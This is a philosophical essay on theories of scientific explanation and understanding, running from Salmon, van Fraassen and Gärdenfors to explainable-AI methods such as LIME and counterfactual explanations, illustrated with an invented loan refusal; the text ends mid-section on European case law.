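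Their argument is convincing about what people should do at a given time, but less so about what they should say when they turn out to have been wrong. For decades many doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused many of them. On Salmon's account, stress had never explained those ulcers, even when doctors thought it did, whereas on van Fraassen's it explained them relative to a theory that doctors later gave up. Van Fraassen can add that the old theory was wrong about observable facts, such as which treatments cure ulcers. So the two accounts disagree in substance only about theories that fit all the observable facts but differ about what lies behind them.

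Someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct, and not just acceptable at the time, has a reason to keep the ideal text as a standard. The text can serve as a standard even if nobody has a copy, just as a witness's statement can be false even if nobody can check it.

A more serious weakness is that the ideal text relies on an unexplained notion of relevance. Railton defined the text as containing all the *relevant* causal and lawful connections. Whether the text for the tower's height should include the length of its shadow depends on whether effects can explain their causes, which Salmon and van Fraassen disagreed about. Salmon could exclude the shadow with his theory of causal processes, but Hitchcock's example of the chalked billiard ball shows that tracing processes does not always settle what is relevant. The repair separates choosing what to tell a person from determining what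 is relevant, but it does not make the second task easier.

### Epistemic, pragmatic or both?

Salmon counted the pragmatic account as epistemic because, in his scheme, Hempel, Greeno and van Fraassen all analyse explanation by what it does for knowledge, such as showing that an event was to be expected, reducing uncertainty or answering a question. He added that the form of the question is crucial on the erotetic view but matters little to a supporter of the ontic conception, who looks for the mechanism however people ask about it.

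Other writers treat the pragmatic account as a separate category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, for example, gives pragmatic theories their own section. The encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* conjectures that this use of "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of how particular speakers use language in particular contexts. This is correct for van Fraassen, who took the term from Charles Morris's division of the study of language into syntax, semantics and pragmatics.

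The philosopher Kareem Khalifa offered a way to draw the lines more precisely. Khalifa (2016), in *Ontic, Epistemic, and Pragmatic Models of Explanation*, classifies theories by what they imply about statements of the form "$x$ explains why $y$":

- A theory is **ontic** if no such statement is true relative to one person and not true relative to another.
- A theory is **epistemic** if some such statement is true relative to one body of knowledge and not true relative to another.
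- A theory is **pragmatic** if some such statement is true relative to one person and not true relative to another.

Khalifa also stipulates that whatever is relative to a body of knowledge is relative to a person. Every epistemic theory is therefore pragmatic, so the basic division is between impersonal and personal theories. He accepts that the stipulation needs more defence.

Surprisingly, these definitions classify Hempel's deductive model as ontic, because it does not depend on what anyone knows, even though Hempel's theory was Salmon's leading example of the epistemic conception. Only the statistical model counts as epistemic, and the stipulation makes it pragmatic too, although Hempel took no account of who was asking. Khalifa's test classifies theories by whether the truth about what explains what can vary, whereas Salmon classified them by their account of what an explanation is.

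Van Fraassen's theory is pragmatic by Khalifa's definition, but it may be less personal than it looks. According to the encyclopedia's notes, some context-dependence disappears once people state the question in full. "Why is this conductor bent?" has different answers in different contexts. But if someone asks why this conductor is bent while the others are straight, it may be an objective matter whether a given fact accounts for the difference. The notes conclude that a thoroughly pragmatic theory must claim that some context-dependence remains even then. Some does remain in van Fraassen's theory, because the evaluation of an answer depends on the theories and facts that people accept.

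Salmon's combined account is partly impersonal and partly personal, in Khalifa's terms. On this account, the facts that explain the height of the Chevalier's tower are the same whoever asks, but which of them one should mention depends on the listener, such as a guest annoyed about the shade.

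## What it means to understand something better

A guest who learns why the Chevalier built his tower so high gains a fact. In his 1978 address, Salmon asked whether explanations give people anything besides more facts. He considered the demon imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the complete state of the world at one moment and all the laws of nature, and can calculate everything that has happened or will happen. Salmon asked what the demon would gain from explanations, since its description of the world already has no gaps.

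Salmon later called this "a particularly inept way to put the question", since a demon that is never puzzled would never ask why anything happened. But the same question arises for people. On Hempel's theory, an astronomer who can use the laws of motion to predict every eclipse for a century already has everything an explanation provides. If explanations improve her understanding, they must add something else.

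Part of the answer depends on what counts as a description. In a narrow sense, a description of the air in a room covers only what people can observe, such as its warmth and haziness. In a wider sense, it also covers the molecules and their collisions. Someone with a complete description in the narrow sense could still learn about hidden mechanisms, but Laplace's demon could not, because its description already includes them.

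Salmon concluded that explanations increase understanding in three ways:

1. They give people knowledge of the hidden mechanisms that produce a phenomenon.
2. They organize what people know so that it rests on fewer assumptions.
3. They supply a missing fact that answers a why-question.

He accepted all three, though he recognized that other philosophers would treat one as fundamental. Of the three, only better organization could help the demon. It has all the facts, but it might hold them as an enormous list without noticing that a few imply the rest.

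### What the boy and the physicist learn

Salmon's helium balloon example shows how mechanisms and organization can help different people understand. While waiting for take-off, a friend of Salmon's asked a boy with a balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy said backwards, but the friend said forwards and won a miniature bottle of Scotch from a flight attendant who bet against him.

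The explanation in terms of air pressure can be made exact. When the plane accelerates at a rate $a$, the difference in pressure between the back and front of the cabin pushes the balloon forward with a force $Ma$, where $M$ is the mass of the air it displaces. The balloon has a smaller mass, $m$, and needs a force of only $ma$ to keep up with the plane. The remaining force pushes it forward relative to the seats:

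$$F = (M - m)a$$

For example, if the balloon displaces 17 grams of air, has a mass of 6 grams and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the remaining force is 0.033 newtons.

The explanation from Einstein's equivalence principle leads to a similar formula. On the ground, a force of $(M - m)g$ pushes the balloon up, against gravity. Accelerating the plane has the same effect as adding a gravitational pull towards the rear, so a force of $(M - m)a$ pushes the balloon forward, against that pull.

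Salmon was right that the pressure explanation helps the boy more. He probably expected the balloon to be pressed backwards as he was, and had not considered the air. Once he considers it, he can work out that the balloon will move backwards when the plane brakes. Telling him that the balloon moves forward for the same reason that it rises helps only if he knows why it rises. He is used to balloons rising, but that is different from understanding why they do. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, makes this point about radios and refrigerators, which are familiar to everyone but understood by few.

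A physicist could work out the pressure difference for herself, so she would learn little from hearing about it. The equivalence principle may teach her more, by showing that two facts she had treated separately have the same explanation. If she had already made this connection, neither explanation would improve her understanding.

Explanations from general principles can be easier to follow than causal ones. In another of Salmon's examples, a mother locks the brakes on a baby carriage, but her baby moves it along the hall by rocking and bouncing. Another mother advises her to leave the brakes off, and the carriage then hardly moves. A causal explanation would list every push between the baby and the carriage and show that they cancel out. It is much easier to say that momentum is conserved and that, without the brakes, the baby has nothing outside the carriage to push against.

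### Counting assumptions

Friedman thought that the essence of scientific understanding was organizing facts so that fewer have to be accepted without explanation. Physicists can deduce from the laws of mechanics how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related. If this were all they could deduce, he argued, they would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But from the same laws they can also derive how fast gases diffuse, how much heat gases absorb, how planets move and how bodies fall. This leaves fewer independent phenomena, which he thought makes the world easier to comprehend.

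He can therefore answer the old complaint that science only replaces one mystery with another. The basic laws may be as mysterious as the facts they explain, but there are fewer laws than facts.

Laws are difficult to count because someone could join Kepler's laws of planetary motion to the law of diffusion with the word "and" and call the result a single law. To prevent this, Friedman counted a statement as one law only if it is not equivalent to several statements that scientists could have sufficient grounds to accept separately. He called a statement that meets this condition K-atomic, where K is the set of laws that scientists accept. The joined law is not K-atomic, because the evidence for Kepler's laws is not evidence about diffusion.

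Salmon objected that this test also splits up real laws. Newton's law of gravitation is equivalent to three statements, each with its own evidence:

- **Two astronomical bodies attract each other.** The motions of the planets and the moon support this.
- **An astronomical body and a small one attract each other.** Falling apples support this.
- **Two small bodies attract each other.** The physicist Henry Cavendish's experiment with a torsion balance supports this.

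Almost any general law can be divided in this way. If no law counts as a single law, Friedman cannot show that mechanics reduces the number of laws.

Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. One pattern in Newtonian physics is to list the forces on a body, apply the law that force equals mass times acceleration, and calculate the motion. Physicists use this same pattern for planets, pendulums and cannonballs, so it doesn't matter how many statements they divide the law of gravitation into. On Kitcher's view, the best explanations belong to the system that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided the patterns are demanding. "God wanted it, and whatever God wants happens" is not demanding, because it fits any event. But Kitcher gave no exact rule for weighing the number of patterns against how demanding they are, so his account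 still doesn't provide a simple count.

It is also unclear whose understanding such a count would measure. Hempel had left understanding out of his theory because he thought it varied from person to person. Friedman replied that something can be psychological without being subjective. A belief, for example, is a state of a person's mind, but whether it is rational on given evidence does not depend on who holds it. This is a good reply, but Friedman's K contains the laws the scientific community accepts. The boy on the plane has never heard of the law of diffusion, so deriving it from mechanics does not reduce the number of things he has to take for granted. A count that measured his understanding would have to start from his own beliefs.

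### A gain in probability

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a theory that does start from a person's beliefs. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), he held that an explanans must increase the "belief value" of the explanandum relative to a knowledge situation. Like Hempel, he had to deal with the fact that a known event already has a probability of 1. He did so by removing the event from the person's beliefs, changing the other beliefs as little as possible, and then asking how far the explanans raises the event's probability.

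Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out a version from Gärdenfors's 1988 book. Let $P$ stand for the person's present probabilities and $P^-_E$ for the probabilities that remain after removing the event $E$. For someone who knows that $E$ happened, $X$ explains $E$ if

1. $P^-_E(E \mid X) > P^-_E(E)$, and
2. $P(X) < 1$, which means that the person does not already know $X$.

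Suppose that Anna's basement flooded during a storm and she asks why. Leaving aside what she knows about the flood, she thinks there was a 25% chance that the pump would fail. She puts the probability of a flood at 0.9 if it failed and 0.1 if it did not. Her overall probability for a flood is therefore

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$$

When a neighbour tells Anna that the pump failed, her probability for a flood rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose that Ben, who once repaired the pump, thought it had a 75% chance of failing but otherwise agrees with Anna. His probability for a flood starts at 0.7, so the same news raises it by only 0.2. Carla already knew that the pump had failed, so the news explains nothing to her.

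People may also need different kinds of information. In Gärdenfors's example, someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that 70% of asbestos workers develop the disease (an invented figure). A doctor who knows the risk needs to hear about Johansson's work with asbestos, and a stranger who knows neither needs to hear both.

Unlike Hempel, Gärdenfors did not require the final probability to be high. Untreated syphilis can therefore explain a patient's paresis to someone who did not know about the infection. But a physicist who already knows everything relevant about a uranium nucleus can learn nothing that would have made its decay more probable. For her, the decay has no explanation in Gärdenfors's sense, whereas Salmon and Railton thought physics explains it.

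Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by the difference between the two probabilities. Chajewska and Halpern prefer the ratio. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 seems much more impressive than one from 0.500001 to 0.51, although the differences are equal.

A false belief can produce the same gain. Suppose the pump was working and a blocked drain caused the flood. If Anna believes her neighbour, her probability still rises from 0.3 to 0.9, because neither condition requires $X$ to be true. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she is wrong about why the basement flooded.

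Requiring $X$ to be true would rule out the story about the pump, but would not be enough. The basement carpet may be soaked, which makes a flood almost certain but doesn't explain it. Chajewska and Halpern give a similar example, in which a doctor says that David has a disease. David's symptom explains why the doctor believes this, but not why David has the disease. They also point out that "the basement flooded and a coin landed heads" would get the highest possible score, since it entails that the basement flooded.

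Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore keep Gärdenfors's idea that explanations depend on what a person knows, but replace the rise in probability with causation. Roughly, an explanation is something the person doesn't know for certain that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event. This excludes the carpet as an explanation. The definition also allows for causes that explain little by themselves. If a forest burned down only because two arsonists each dropped a match, each match was a cause of the fire, but someone who hears about one arsonist will still want to know about the other. The definition still does not require the explanation to be true, so a pump failure could explain the flood to Anna even though the pump was working.

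Another approach is to measure what the explanation enables a person to do. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats explanation as a kind of communication, and in its formal model an explanation is better the more it improves the listener's decisions. By this measure, the neighbour's story is worse than no explanation if it leads Anna to replace a working pump and leave the drain blocked.

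### Feeling that one understands

Anna may well feel that she understands the flood. Hempel and Salmon both warned against judging explanations by such feelings. Hempel and Oppenheim rejected the idea that explaining something means making it familiar. Salmon found the word "understanding" very vague and worried that its association with human empathy would lead people to explain nature in human terms. He admitted that a myth might be more satisfying than a scientific account, but thought the scientific account gives better understanding because we have better reason to think it is true.

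Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, but that scientists and others still use it to judge explanations. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened.

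Hindsight bias is also a practical problem for Gärdenfors's measure. Anna has to judge how likely a flood would have seemed if she had not known it happened. If she would have said 0.3 but now thinks she would have said 0.6, she will underestimate how much the explanation added.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, including zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Each student then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and they stayed low after the students tried to answer a test question, such as how someone could pick a cylinder lock. After reading an expert's explanation, the students rated their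 new understanding higher, which suggests that they had not simply become less willing to give high ratings. A second study, with 33 undergraduates, had similar results.

Ratings fell little or not at all when people had to recall facts, describe procedures or retell the plots of films, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. People notice at once when they can't name a country's capital, but they can go for years without noticing that they don't know how a zipper works.

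*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people can also lower their ratings of how well they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. The drop therefore does not always come from finding a gap in their knowledge of the thing they rated. Trying to explain a zipper, for example, may make people more cautious about what they know in general.

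*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. This is plausible, though experiments in which students explain household devices are only indirect evidence about scientists working in their own fields.

### Grasping an explanation or being able to use it

If feelings are unreliable, understanding must be something else. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that to understand why something happened is to grasp a correct explanation of it. His slogan is "No understanding without explanation". On this view, Anna does not understand why the flood happened, because her explanation is incorrect.

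Khalifa has a similar view but concentrates on what makes one person's understanding better than another's. A fact usually has several correct explanations, which are related to one another. A person's understanding improves as she grasps more of these explanations and how they are related, or as her grasp of them comes closer to scientific knowledge. Minimal understanding is having a roughly correct belief about what explains the fact, while ideal understanding would be complete scientific knowledge of its explanations. This account fits the balloon example well, since the boy's understanding improves when he learns about the air pressure, and the physicist's improves when she connects this with gravity.

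De Regt thinks of understanding as an ability. He says that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on scientists' skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

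*An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that Trout also identifies understanding with what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. But Trout treats understanding as an objective property of a person, whereas de Regt lets it vary with context.

The two approaches are closer than they first appear, because someone who cannot work out what happens when the plane brakes has probably not grasped the pressure explanation. But the ability to predict is not enough. A person with a barometer can predict storms without understanding them, and users of AI who pass a test of predicting a model's outputs may not understand those outputs either. The relevant ability, which Hitchcock and Woodward emphasized, is working out how the outcome would differ if its causes were different.

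The main disagreement is about whether a theory must be true to provide understanding. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers have argued that it only needs to be effective, and they discuss the phlogiston theory as an example. Chemists who accepted this theory thought that a metal loses phlogiston when it turns to a powder called calx. They also thought that charcoal contains a lot of phlogiston, so they expected heating the calx with charcoal to restore the metal, which it does.

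But this success doesn't show that understanding is possible without truth. The chemists were right that turning metal to calx is the same kind of process as burning, and that charcoal can reverse it. Strevens and Khalifa can say that the chemists understood this much because it was true. The false part of the theory, that metals lose something when they turn to calx, made it hard to explain why they gain weight. Simplified models can also improve understanding if they are right about what the outcome depends on. Anna's belief about the pump doesn't meet even this condition, because the flood did not depend on the pump.

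### Comparing one person's understanding with another's

Philosophers usually say that understanding, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) develops a logic for this idea. Someone may know that the Earth orbits the Sun without understanding why. A child, a student and a researcher may all understand why, but to increasingly demanding standards.

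In Wei's logic, each explanation has a grade. A person understands why something is so at level $n$ if she knows that it is so and has a single explanation, of grade $n$ or higher, that is available to her in every situation she considers possible. Her degree of understanding is the highest level she reaches. Let $\deg_i(\varphi)$ be person $i$'s degree of understanding of why $\varphi$ is true. Then $i$ understands why $\varphi$ better than $j$ does if

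$$j \text{ knows } \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad \deg_i(\varphi) > \deg_j(\varphi)$$

If the bystander is at level 0, the child at level 1, the student at level 2 and the researcher at level 3, each understands the orbit better than those at lower levels.

The logic also distinguishes vague explanations from specific ones. Suppose Anna learns only that either the pump or the drain was the cause. She can combine the two explanations into one that covers both possibilities, but the combined explanation has a lower grade than either one alone because it does not identify which applies.

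Wei leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another. It might be how specific an explanation is, how well it fits with other knowledge, or how well it holds when circumstances change. Explanations in the logic are also abstract items that need not describe real causes. The logic can therefore rank people's understanding once someone has graded their explanations, but cannot determine whether the grades are right.

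A single scale may also be too simple. Suppose an engineer knows exactly how the air pushes the balloon but has never connected this with gravity, while a physicist knows the equivalence principle but has never thought about the air. In Wei's logic, either one of them understands the balloon's movement better or they understand it equally well. Salmon mentions his student Kenneth Gemes's suggestion that philosophers list the virtues of explanatory theories and score each one separately. If we scored people the same way, the engineer would do better on mechanisms and the physicist on unification, and neither would have to rank higher overall.

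## How the epistemic standard is applied to AI outputs

A person can have every fact about an AI model's computation and still not understand its output, whereas someone who doesn't know why a balloon moves forward in an accelerating plane usually lacks some fact about the air. A neural network multiplies its input numbers by values called weights and passes the results through successive layers of similar steps. Whoever owns the network can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication.

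In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, which is a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In a clinic, its classifications matched those of expert radiologists 90% of the time across four categories. One could trace the millions of multiplications that led from the pixels of one woman's mammogram to the output "dense", but neither she nor her doctor would learn much from them.

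*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and intelligibility. The whole model and its training data might completely explain a decision, but nobody could understand it all. Any explanation a person can understand leaves something out and is only approximately correct. By an epistemic standard, what to leave out depends on who is asking and why.

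### Three ways to explain one refusal

Suppose that a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications from 0 to 1 and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. Dana applies. Her file gives her income as €35,000, her score is 0.38, and the bank refuses her. (All the figures about Dana are invented.)

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a method from 2016 that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. The program makes many altered copies of Dana's application and runs each copy $z$ through the network to get a score $f(z)$. It then looks for a simple function $g$, usually a linear one, that keeps this sum small:

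$$\sum_z w(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The factor $w(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble Dana's application more closely, so $g$ fits best near her case. It might add about 0.015 to her score for an extra €1,000 of income and subtract about 0.02 for an extra €1,000 of debt. Dana learns which inputs matter most in her case and whether they raise or lower her score. The formula can be inaccurate for applications less like hers. It implies that she would reach 0.5 with an income of €43,000, but if extra income counts for less as income rises, she would need more than that.

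A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for people affected by automated decisions. Dana might read: "We refused your application because your income was €35,000. If it had been €45,000, we would have offered you a loan." A program finds such a statement by trying altered versions of the application until the outcome changes. It doesn't need access to the network's internal workings, and Dana can understand the result without mathematics. But the statement covers only one alternative and doesn't explain why income counts for so much. One refusal also has many counterfactual explanations. Paying off some debt might have worked too, so someone has to decide which change to mention.

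Other systems produce explanations in ordinary language, and what these reveal about the system depends on how they were produced. One program labels a photograph as a Western Grebe and adds that the bird has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. It looks for visible features that distinguish the species from similar ones. Another program explains that a self-driving car is moving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. It uses information from inside the driving system about which parts of the scene influenced that system. A language model might tell Dana that her income is low for the size of the loan, and she could then ask it follow-up questions, but its account of its own output may be a rationalization.

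### Means and ends

In 2023 the philosopher Oliver Buchholz proposed a way to organize these methods that starts from the epistemic conception in Salmon's 1984 book. He interprets this conception as being about the relation between an explanation and a person who asks for it, constructs it or receives it. On this reading, the structure of an explanation matters mainly because of what that person needs.

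This use of "epistemic" is narrower than Salmon's. He applied the label chiefly to a theory he rejected. The narrower use fits van Fraassen's account of why-questions much better than it fits Hempel's theory, and it is not subject to Salmon's objection about improbable events.

Buchholz combines this reading with means-end epistemology, which holds that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their epistemic end. Explaining a model is an epistemic end because it aims to change what someone believes or understands. He analyses it using four questions: what the explanation is about (the topic), who it is for (the stakeholder), why they want it (the goal) and which method produces it (the instrument). The topic and stakeholder define the epistemic end, and the instrument is the means to it. Achieving that end may serve a further goal, such as contesting a decision.

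In Dana's case, the topic is the outcome of her own application. If her goal is to check for mistakes, a counterfactual suits her well. Suppose she earns €53,000, but a clerk swapped the digits and entered €35,000, a kind of error that Buchholz also uses as an example. When she reads that €45,000 would have been enough, she knows something is wrong with her file. She would not have found the error in a print-out of the weights.

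If she does earn €35,000 and wants a loan next year, the same statement could mislead her. She might move to a job that pays €45,000, apply again and get another low score because she has been in the job for only a month. The counterfactual held her time in the job fixed, but changing jobs resets it. Buchholz takes this objection from work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues. He concludes that counterfactuals are good for identifying and contesting a bad decision but poor for finding out how to get a better one.

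The bank's auditor wants to know whether the network treats applicants lawfully. She needs to understand its behaviour across all applications, and she can learn almost nothing about that from Dana's counterfactual. She could use a surrogate model, such as a decision tree fitted to the network's scores for thousands of applicants. If the tree splits applicants by postcode near the top, she has reason to check whether the network is in effect sorting them by ethnic group. She also needs to know where the tree's results differ from the network's, since the tree could miss an unlawful pattern that affects only a few people.

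The developer wants to correct the network, and so needs technical detail that would be useless to Dana. If the auditor's tree shows that scores hardly rise with income above €40,000, the developer has to find out what causes this, perhaps by studying the network's layers or checking how many high earners were in the training data. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that XAI researchers tend to divide a system up and explain it piece by piece, which doesn't show how it works as a whole. They think safety requires this wider understanding.

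The explanation a person needs depends on their question as well as their expertise. If Dana is interested in machine learning, she may want to know both why the bank refused her and how the network works. Other writers had matched explanations to types of stakeholder, but Buchholz points out that this doesn't cover one person with two questions.

Buchholz's account is good at showing that a method is wrong for a purpose, but it is less clear about how accurate an explanation must be. LIME was intended to help users trust a model. Buchholz doubts that it will, because many users lack the mathematical background, and suggests that simple text like the bird program's might work better. But that text describes the photograph, not the classifier's internal states, so it could lead people to trust a classifier that relies on the wrong features. If trust is the goal, a misleading explanation could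 achieve it very well. Buchholz could reply that an explanation has to achieve its epistemic end first, and that giving someone false beliefs about the classifier doesn't achieve it. He would then need to say how accurate those beliefs must be.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, had already addressed this. They hold that a reason counts as an explanation in a given context only if it meets three conditions:

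1. It is relevant to the purpose of the question.
2. It gives the hearer the power to act in a more informed way.
3. It is at least an approximation of the truth.

Telling Dana that the algorithm's output was "no" gives her a reason for the refusal, but she can't do anything with it. Such an answer has been compared to telling a child "Because I said so." Whether an answer meets the epistemic standard also depends on the hearer. A car is red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, but this explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what a wavelength is.

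Besold and Uckelman don't require an explanation to be fully true, because they think that requirement would rule out too much of science. Successive models of the atom explained more and more, although physicists later found the earlier ones to be wrong. They set aside the question of how much truth an explanation needs.

Dana's case suggests that the answer depends on the second condition. According to the LIME formula, she needs an income of €43,000. This is approximately true, since the real figure is €45,000. The estimate is accurate enough to show her that a small pay rise will not help, but if she takes on extra work to earn exactly €43,000, the bank will refuse her again.

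Besold and Uckelman are also inconsistent about false explanations. They list approximate truth as a necessary condition, but then treat the story that Zeus causes thunder as a bad explanation rather than as no explanation. They go too far when they conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what each person knows is private. The bank can ask Dana what would have happened if she had earned €50,000, and her answer will be some evidence of what she has understood.

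The philosopher Andrés Páez gives up full truth in a different way, by proposing in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that XAI aim at understanding rather than explanation. He keeps the traditional requirement that explanations be true but argues that nobody can meet it for the decisions of an opaque network. People can gain understanding from things that are not strictly true. A subway map, for example, distorts distances and tunnel positions but helps passengers because it has the right lines, stations and connections. In his view, a decision tree or linear formula can help people understand a network in the same way, as long as they know where the tree or formula stops being reliable. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* likewise points out that idealized scientific models provide genuine understanding of things they misrepresent.

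Mapmakers know where the tunnels run and choose what to distort, but when someone fits a tree to a neural network, the errors fall wherever the fit is poor. That may be where an applicant like Dana needs the tree to be right, so someone has to check that it is right about what the outcome depends on.

In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adds that people show they understand a system by using it successfully. They can work out what it would do in other circumstances, repair it, improve it or even game it. He finds counterfactual explanations inadequate by this test because they tell Dana how to change the output but not why it changes. He prefers surrogate models because someone with a decision tree can follow its other branches to see what would happen in many different cases.

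One of his examples is a list of if-then rules for predicting strokes. The list is about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use and predicts about as well as some opaque methods. But it makes the predictions itself, so it is an alternative to an opaque model rather than a way of understanding one. A hospital might not need the opaque model if such a list is accurate enough.

### Whether Hempel's and Salmon's models fit a neural network

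Erasmus and colleagues reject Páez's claim that nobody can explain an opaque network in the traditional sense. They argue that four models from the philosophy of science already apply to the mammogram network:

- **Deductive-nomological:** From the weights, the connections, the pixel values and the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class, one can deduce how it will classify a particular image.
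- **Inductive-statistical:** The training procedure and the training data make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
- **Causal-mechanical:** Signals pass between the network's nodes and interact, which leads to the output.
- **New mechanist:** The nodes and layers are the parts of a mechanism, and sending signals is what they do.

Their main argument is that a complex explanation is still an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred more detailed laws that together entail that law. The longer deduction is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction, so complexity makes a network harder to understand without making it harder to explain.

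On this view, people need interpretation, which means replacing an explanation with a more understandable one. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number. For positive inputs, one can say that the output equals the input. This is easier to understand, and it is correct for 3 but wrong for −3. LIME similarly restricts its explanation to cases like Dana's, and even for those the explanation is approximate.

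Erasmus and colleagues in effect reject the epistemic standard as a test of what counts as an explanation. They hold that an explanation has to represent its object accurately, and that whether anyone understands it is a separate matter.

Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is just whatever produced the output, every output has one, and the thesis is trivial. If the thesis is that people can always give a true description that explains the output, he thinks it is false. His objections to the four models vary in strength.

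His best objection to the deductive version is that a list of weights is not a law. It is a long conjunction of facts about one artefact, and Hempel said explicitly that such conjunctions don't count as laws. But the network does better on another of Hempel's tests than the generalization about the bald members of the Greenbury School Board, because anyone who runs the network can find out how it would have classified a different mammogram.

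Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. This seems to confuse whether the training data determine the weights with whether anyone can find out what the weights are. Even if the data don't determine them, the network's owner has the weights in a file once training is over and can read them. A patient may be unable to check them, but that would be because the file is kept secret.

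His objection to the statistical version is more convincing. Hempel meant his model to explain particular events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why the network is accurate in general. If a woman asks why the network classified her mammogram as dense, telling her that it is usually right doesn't answer her question.

Páez objects to the two causal models, arguing that the signals in a network are numbers, not physical processes. The computer's circuits contain physical processes, but he sees no way to match them to the mathematics, and different runs can use different parts of the hardware. He is right that numbers don't transmit marks in Salmon's sense. But engineers design circuits so that their physical states correspond to arithmetic, so tracing the physical process looks impractical rather than impossible.

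The deductive version holds up best, though it depends on whether a network's behaviour is lawlike enough. The two sides disagree less about what to offer a patient, since neither thinks a list of weights would help her and both see a use for simpler models. But Páez underrates a point that Erasmus and colleagues raise. Nobody could write Railton's ideal explanatory text, but for a neural network part of it already exists in a file, and researchers can check a simple explanation against what the network does. They can't learn from the file why training produced those weights, or whether the network responds to dense tissue or to something that often appears alongside it.

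### What the methods assume about explanations

Mattioli and colleagues ask what the inventors of XAI methods assume an explanation is. They compare four methods that work backwards from an image classifier's output to show which parts of the image mattered. The oldest calculates how quickly the output changes as each input changes. For Dana, it would give something like the 0.015 per €1,000 of income. Mattioli and colleagues think this method rests on the assumption that an explanation exists in the model and that people can discover it by calculation.

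A method called layer-wise relevance propagation instead defines an explanation as a set of contributions from the inputs that roughly add up to the output. Another method, integrated gradients, explains an output only by comparing it with the output for a reference input. It would divide the gap between Dana's score and a reference applicant's score among her income, debts and other inputs. If the reference applicant earned the same as Dana but had no debts, debt would account for much of the gap and income for none.

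Mattioli and colleagues recommend that researchers choose methods whose assumptions match those of their own field. Medical researchers, for example, assume that diseases exist regardless of what anyone thinks, so they should avoid methods that treat explanations as dependent on human minds. This advice is too strict if it means judging a method by how its inventors argued for it, because other researchers can test the same method differently. Mattioli and colleagues allow for this, noting that later work may have validated some methods from other perspectives.

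One way to apply the epistemic standard is to ask whether an explanation looks right to people. The original evidence for layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, was mostly that its pictures look right. But an explanation that matches what people already expect may teach them nothing, and if the model relies on something unexpected, the correct picture will look wrong.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, focuses on the exchange between the person who gives an explanation and the person who receives it. An analyst at the bank interprets the evidence about the network, then selects some of it and presents it to Dana, which Zhong calls "sense-giving". Dana has to interpret what she reads using her own assumptions. If the analyst accurately writes that her income was €10,000 too low, she may wrongly conclude that the bank never lends to anyone who earns less than €45,000. Someone with the same income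 and less debt might get a loan.

This adds to Buchholz's account, since Dana could misread the result even if the bank chose a suitable instrument for her. Zhong's framework records the source and limitations of each claim in an explanation. But Zhong says that using it doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it, and that whether recipients understand is an empirical question.

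### The standard in European law

Buchholz complained that European regulations require transparency without specifying the epistemic end it should serve. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union partly specified one in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

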